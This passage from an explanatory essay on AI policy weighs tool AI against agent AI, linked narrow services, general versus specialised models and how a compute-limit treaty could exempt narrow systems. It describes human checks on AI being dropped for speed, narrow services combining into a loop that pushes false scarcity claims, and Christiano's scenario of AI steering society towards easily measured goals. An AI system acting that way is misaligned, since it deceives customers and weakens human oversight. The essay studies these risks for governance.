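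These objections are much stronger against a general tool than against a narrow system. AlphaZero finds plans that surprise experts, but every plan it can find is a sequence of moves in a game. A search for ways to cure a disease or win an election covers actions in the real world, where an unexpected solution can hurt people. So if the worry is dangerous plans, limiting what a system can plan about is safer than asking a person to approve its plans.

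### Why companies prefer agents

A safe design helps only if people use it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to customers, who want things done, and because acting helps them learn.

The first advantage grows as AI gets faster. If a person's checks take up a share h of a job's time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to write a program and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Skipping the check would save only a seventh of the time. If a later model writes the program in one minute, the check takes 10 of the 11 minutes, and a company that skips it can work 11 times as fast.

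A person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess engine play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just clicking the wrong square.

The second advantage is that an agent can choose what to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An AI that picks the next molecule for a laboratory to test can learn more from 100 tests than one that receives a fixed list. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to give advice. But the proof leaves open that the two could be equally good. For example, AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without acting in the world, and it isn't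 obvious that turning it into an agent would help much.

Karnofsky (2016) announced a change of view on AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. The original proposal had also relied on seeing how a program reached its conclusions, which deep learning made very hard. Karnofsky still thought that tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

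Events have mostly supported Gwern's argument. AI companies now sell agents that write and run code, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that they build agents because users want them. Jamming has also pushed drone makers in Ukraine to build more autonomous drones.

Still, competition doesn't always force people to hand decisions to machines. Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed matters, from strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and leaders usually have time to consider advice. A general may need a machine to shoot down a missile but doesn't need one to decide whether to start a war. In some cases, however, such as a nuclear warning, a leader may have only minutes to make a strategic decision. Laws can also change which systems are profitable. Aguirre's liability rules would make the most dangerous agents more expensive to sell,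 which is a better response to Gwern than hoping companies will choose tools on their own.

### Many narrow services joined together

A collection of narrow systems may not itself be narrow. Suppose a shop uses four services. One predicts what customers will buy, another writes advertisements, a third sets prices, and a fourth gives next week's budget to the campaigns that made the most money last week. If false claims that stock is running out increase sales, the fourth service will move the budget towards campaigns that make them. Nobody asked for dishonest advertising, and none of the services has a goal beyond its own task. But together they act on the world, measure the result and adjust, as a trading program does.

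Drexler warned in his 2019 report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for more research on how to prevent linked services from behaving like an agent. He also said that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents on purpose. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo found the report's ideas important but doubted many of its conclusions.

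A simple remedy for the shop is to have a person set the budget. This breaks the loop at a point that an engineer can find by looking at how the services connect. Finding such a point is harder when the services belong to different companies, as in the flash crash of 2010, because there may be nobody who knows all the connections.

### The exchange between Ngo and Christiano

In 2021 Ngo wrote an essay about the risks of narrow AI that isn't an agent. One section criticised an influential scenario by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In that scenario, AI helps companies and governments pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, while people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want.

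Ngo took the scenario to be about narrow systems and argued that powerful narrow AI should improve people's ability to steer in many ways. Christiano agreed that it would, but said that Ngo had misread the argument. The scenario was not about narrowness, and its systems understood the world in detail and adapted their behaviour to achieve goals.

Ngo then suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society towards political polarisation, though only weakly and without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast. A better toaster makes better toast but never gets better at steering the world. Christiano was worried about systems whose influence over the future would keep growing as their abilities improved.

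Ngo removed the section from one version of the essay and kept it, with the discussion, in another. Christiano's scenario is therefore poor evidence that narrow AI is dangerous, though it is easy to mistake for an argument about narrow AI. The rest of Ngo's essay didn't depend on it. Ngo called the analysis speculative and ended with several questions, including whether advanced narrow AI would make misuse, war between great powers or a global dictatorship more likely, none of which requires an AI with goals of its own.

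### General and specialised models since 2023

Society would lose less by giving up general AI if specialised systems could do the same work. But on tasks that mostly involve language, general models have been outperforming specialised ones. Bloomberg, the financial information company, announced a language model built for finance in March 2023, and researchers soon found that GPT-4 beat it on several financial tests without any special training in finance. General language models have also taken many of the top places in the main annual translation contest.

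AI for mathematics changed just as quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

Translation complicates Drexler's argument because it was his main example of a safe, bounded service. He correctly expected that a better translator would need broad knowledge of the world. But many people now use general models for this narrow task, and those models can also write malware.

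Specialised systems have done better where the data are measurements and the output isn't text. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, learned from about 40 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from a large collection of structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories. Nobody could expect a language model to learn the same skill just by reading about proteins. Chess engines also remain far ahead of language models at chess.

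*Keep the Future Human* estimates that AlphaFold used only a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4. Some of the most useful scientific systems would therefore be allowed under even a very low limit on compute. *Keep the Future Human* also argues that AI tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. This is plausible partly because those tools include general models with limited autonomy. A world with only narrow systems would still have AI weather forecasts and protein structure predictions, but it would lose most of what people now use chatbots and coding assistants for.

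Banning general agents would also make biological design tools harder for beginners to use, though experts could still run them.

### Writing an exemption for narrow systems

A treaty that banned general AI would need to say which systems it leaves alone. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that shows how this might work. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Without exemptions, five well-known models would fare as follows:

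| Model | What it does | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | 2 × 10²⁰ | Allowed |
| AlphaGo Zero | Plays Go | More than 10²³ | Monitored |
| GPT-3 | Writes text | 3 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| Evo 2 | Models and writes DNA | 2 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GPT-4 | General-purpose language model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

The limits apply equally to a Go program and a language model, so the draft lets the agreement's technical body make exceptions. The draft's examples include self-driving cars and medical technology, and the body could approve other fields it considers safe. An exempt developer might be able to train a model above the usual limit under supervision.

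Exempting systems by field causes two problems. First, a genome model could qualify as medical technology even though it might help someone design a dangerous virus. Second, developers in an exempt field may still use general models. In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. If regulators exempted everything meant for cars, a company could train a general model and get it exempted by labeling it a driving system.

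Inspectors could look at the training data instead. A model trained only on camera recordings and steering commands is unlikely to learn chemistry, whereas one trained on much of the internet probably will. California's definition of a foundation model is also based partly on training data. But Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough. A strict rule on data might keep driving models narrow but lead to more crashes.

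Compute limits also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study finding that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of general models, then in five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁶ today, because 2.5⁵ is about 98. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit, and a growing number of narrow systems would then need exemptions.

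### Superhuman hackers, persuaders and AI researchers

The hardest cases are systems that are superhuman at one dangerous thing. Transformer compares such a system to a toddler with a gun, since it could be deadly without being generally intelligent. An AI that was good at hacking wouldn't really be narrow, though a developer might call it that because it only breaks into computers. It would have to read unfamiliar code, write programs and plan many steps ahead, and those skills would also make it a good software engineer.

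A system that wins arguments about any subject would need broad knowledge, but Ngo thinks narrow AI might become very good at emotional manipulation without being able to out-argue people. Many people could provide feedback for training, and the data would stay useful because influencing one person doesn't depend much on the rest of the world and human psychology changes slowly. A superhuman manipulator might therefore be narrow, but that would be a poor reason to exempt it, because someone could use it to win an election or talk an official into revealing secrets.

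An exemption should therefore depend on what else the system can do and how much power its one skill could give to whoever uses it. A weather model passes both tests. A system built only to manipulate people might pass the first but would fail the second. Regulators could write the second test as a list of excluded skills, such as hacking, manipulation, designing pathogens and AI research, though they would have to update the list as they learned about new dangers.

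AI research belongs on the list even when it is all a system does. Drexler expected automated research to improve AI rapidly without any single general agent, and saw this as a reason not to build one. But exempting research systems from a treaty would create a loophole, because a developer barred from training a general model above the compute limit could use one of these systems to find a way of training a general model below it. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into more efficient training methods.
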